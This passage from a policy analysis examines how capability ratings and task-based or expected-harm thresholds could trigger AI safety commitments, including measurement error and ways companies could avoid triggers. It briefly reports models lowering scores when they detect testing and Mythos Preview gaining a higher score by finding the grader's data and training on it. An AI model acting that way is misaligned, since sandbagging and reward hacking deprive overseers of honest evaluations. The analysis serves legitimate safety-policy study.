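| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.09 | 5.2 |
| Normal | 0.25 | 1.23 | 4.8 |
| Straight line | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |

The trigger fires only with the logistic curve, although all three curves rank the models in the same order. A rule could reduce this problem by specifying the curve in advance, or by requiring the ratio to exceed 5 on several reasonable curves. Mythos Preview's result is less sensitive to the choice of curve. Its ratio would rise from 2.7 to 5 only if each point above 145 represented nearly twice as much progress as a point in the baseline period.

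Anterola and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' finding that the ECI's slope is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's later slope was less robust, probably because it depended on a few recent models instead of a long trend. The proposed trigger compares only two models at a time, so it is likely to be sensitive to the choice of benchmarks too.

### Fixed scores

A company could avoid measuring a slope by committing to act when a model reaches a fixed score, such as 160. The main risk is that the same score comes to represent a different level of capability. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Sep 2025)* listed that model at 143 when Epoch tracked 165 models, and Epoch listed it at 142 when it tracked 248. At 15 points a year, one point is about 24 days of progress, so this shift would hardly matter. But a threshold might stay in force for years, while Epoch adds benchmarks and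 could change the two scores that fix the scale.

Measurement error is a larger problem. The 90% interval for the score of 143 ran from 138 to 146, a width equal to about half a year of progress. The leading models' scores can be closer together than that. Before Google released Gemini 3.5 Pro, FutureSearch listed four models with scores of 155, 156, 159 and 161. A threshold of 158 would have triggered stronger safeguards for only two of them, even though intervals that wide around the four scores would overlap.

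### Gaps to a reference model

A trigger based on the gap between two models' ratings avoids some of the drift, because adding a constant to the whole scale moves both ratings equally. Anthropic's policy already has a verbal version of this trigger, which requires the company to publish a new discussion of risk when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview was 9 points above Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that report.

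The reference model should stay the same until the company has completed another full assessment. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, ten releases that each gained 4 points would never set off a 10-point trigger, although the last would be 40 points above the original reference model.

The reference could also be the best model that anyone can download. A company might argue that a new model only slightly ahead of it adds little danger. OpenAI's policy considers other developers' behaviour in a similar way, under the name "marginal risk". But if every developer reasoned like this, they could all advance together to any level of danger without a large gap opening between them.

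### Error and delay in a slope

A slope is harder to measure than a score because it depends on two scores, and both contain errors. An interval from 138 to 146 corresponds to a standard error of about 2.4 points. If two models' errors are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, almost as much as a normal quarter's progress. The table shows how often a trigger would fire with this much error, assuming a baseline of 15 points a year.

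| Actual speed of progress | Doubling, measured over three months | Doubling, measured over a year | Fivefold, measured over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Twice normal | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| Three times normal | 86% | over 99% | 1% |
| Five times normal | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |

A real index would probably do somewhat better, because the two scores come from overlapping benchmarks and so share some of their errors. Even so, a doubling measured over three months gives many false alarms. Measuring over a year nearly removes them, but the company then has to wait that long. The fivefold trigger is quick and avoids false alarms, but it would almost always miss progress at three times the normal speed.

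### Avoiding a trigger

A company gains by publishing the highest of several scores on Arena, but by reporting the lowest when a high score would trigger safety commitments. It can lower the score by giving the model less computing time or by leaving out the hard benchmarks on which the model would stand out. A company that builds its own index has the most freedom to do this, since it also chooses which benchmarks to include.

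A company can avoid a slope trigger just by delaying a release. A 20-point gain over three months is 5.3 times a baseline of 15 points a year, but over four months it is only four times the baseline. The extra month does not slow a feedback loop if the company's researchers are already using the model. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date when a model became available inside the company. They suggest external audits if companies delay releases, because outsiders often do not know that date.

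A model may also lower its own score if it recognises that it is being tested, as Anterola and colleagues note in discussing Anthropic's biology trials. Mythos Preview instead raised its score in one research task by finding the data that the grader used for testing and training its forecasting system on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts, but it can exclude only those it detects.

### Triggers tied to tasks

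A company can avoid most of these problems by triggering its safety commitments when a model completes a specified dangerous task, and nobody then has to decide how much capability a rating point represents. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues favour a simulated 32-step attack on a company network because outsiders can verify whether a model has completed it.

The rule should specify exactly which result triggers a safety commitment. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps but completed the whole attack once, so it would have met a threshold of a single success but not one of an average of 20 steps. The rule must also fix the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts.

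Biology has no equivalent test that covers everything from planning to release. The closest are Anthropic's trials with experts, which compare the quality of laboratory plans written with and without a model. Opus 4 improved the scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold signal Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 cannot support a decision.

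Tasks also become too easy for newer models, as Anthropic's research tasks did. A company can replace them with harder ones, but then it has to decide again what level of success indicates a dangerous capability.

### Triggers tied to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

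Suppose, without AI, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 2,000 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm rises to $400 million, so the model adds $300 million.

The calculation can also include how the company releases the model. If limiting access to vetted users cut the added harm to a tenth, the estimate would fall from $300 million to $30 million. If publishing the weights tripled the harm, the estimate would rise to $900 million. The model's capability rating would be the same in both cases.

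The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage. For a biological attack, Anterola and colleagues list six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. If a model raised the chance of success at planning from 50% to 100%, the chance of completing the whole attack would only double, whereas raising the chance at one practical stage from 1% to 10% would increase it tenfold. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count only improvements at the stages that stop most attackers today, not better answers to planning questions, on which models already score near the maximum.

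This approach's weakness is that many of its numbers are guesses. One estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime is $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber model as illustrative. They propose no number for biology because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there are no outcomes to check an estimate against.

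Expected harm matches the aim of safety rules more closely than any rating does. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But an auditor can check whether a model completed a simulated attack far more easily than whether an estimate of the harm from attacks that have not happened is correct. Harm estimates are more useful for choosing which tasks should count toward a trigger, and for deciding how strict the safeguards should be for each kind of release, than as triggers themselves.

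### Ratings as an early warning

A rating is better suited to deciding when to test a model than when to restrict it. Evaluators can estimate it from benchmark results they already have, often before running slow and expensive tests such as laboratory trials. A jump in scores across many benchmarks can also alert them to abilities that nobody has yet designed a task to measure.

Anthropic acted on a warning of this kind with Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check how an early version behaved before staff began using it widely.

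False alarms matter less when they only lead to more testing. A 14% chance of a false alarm would be too high for a rule that halts development, but acceptable for one that takes a week of evaluators' time. The company could therefore set the trigger low, for example by running every dangerous-capability test whenever a model scores 5 points above the last fully tested model. If ratings rise by 15 points a year, this would happen about every four months. The company should also run the tests on a fixed schedule, to catch a model that has become much better at one dangerous skill without gaining 5 points overall.
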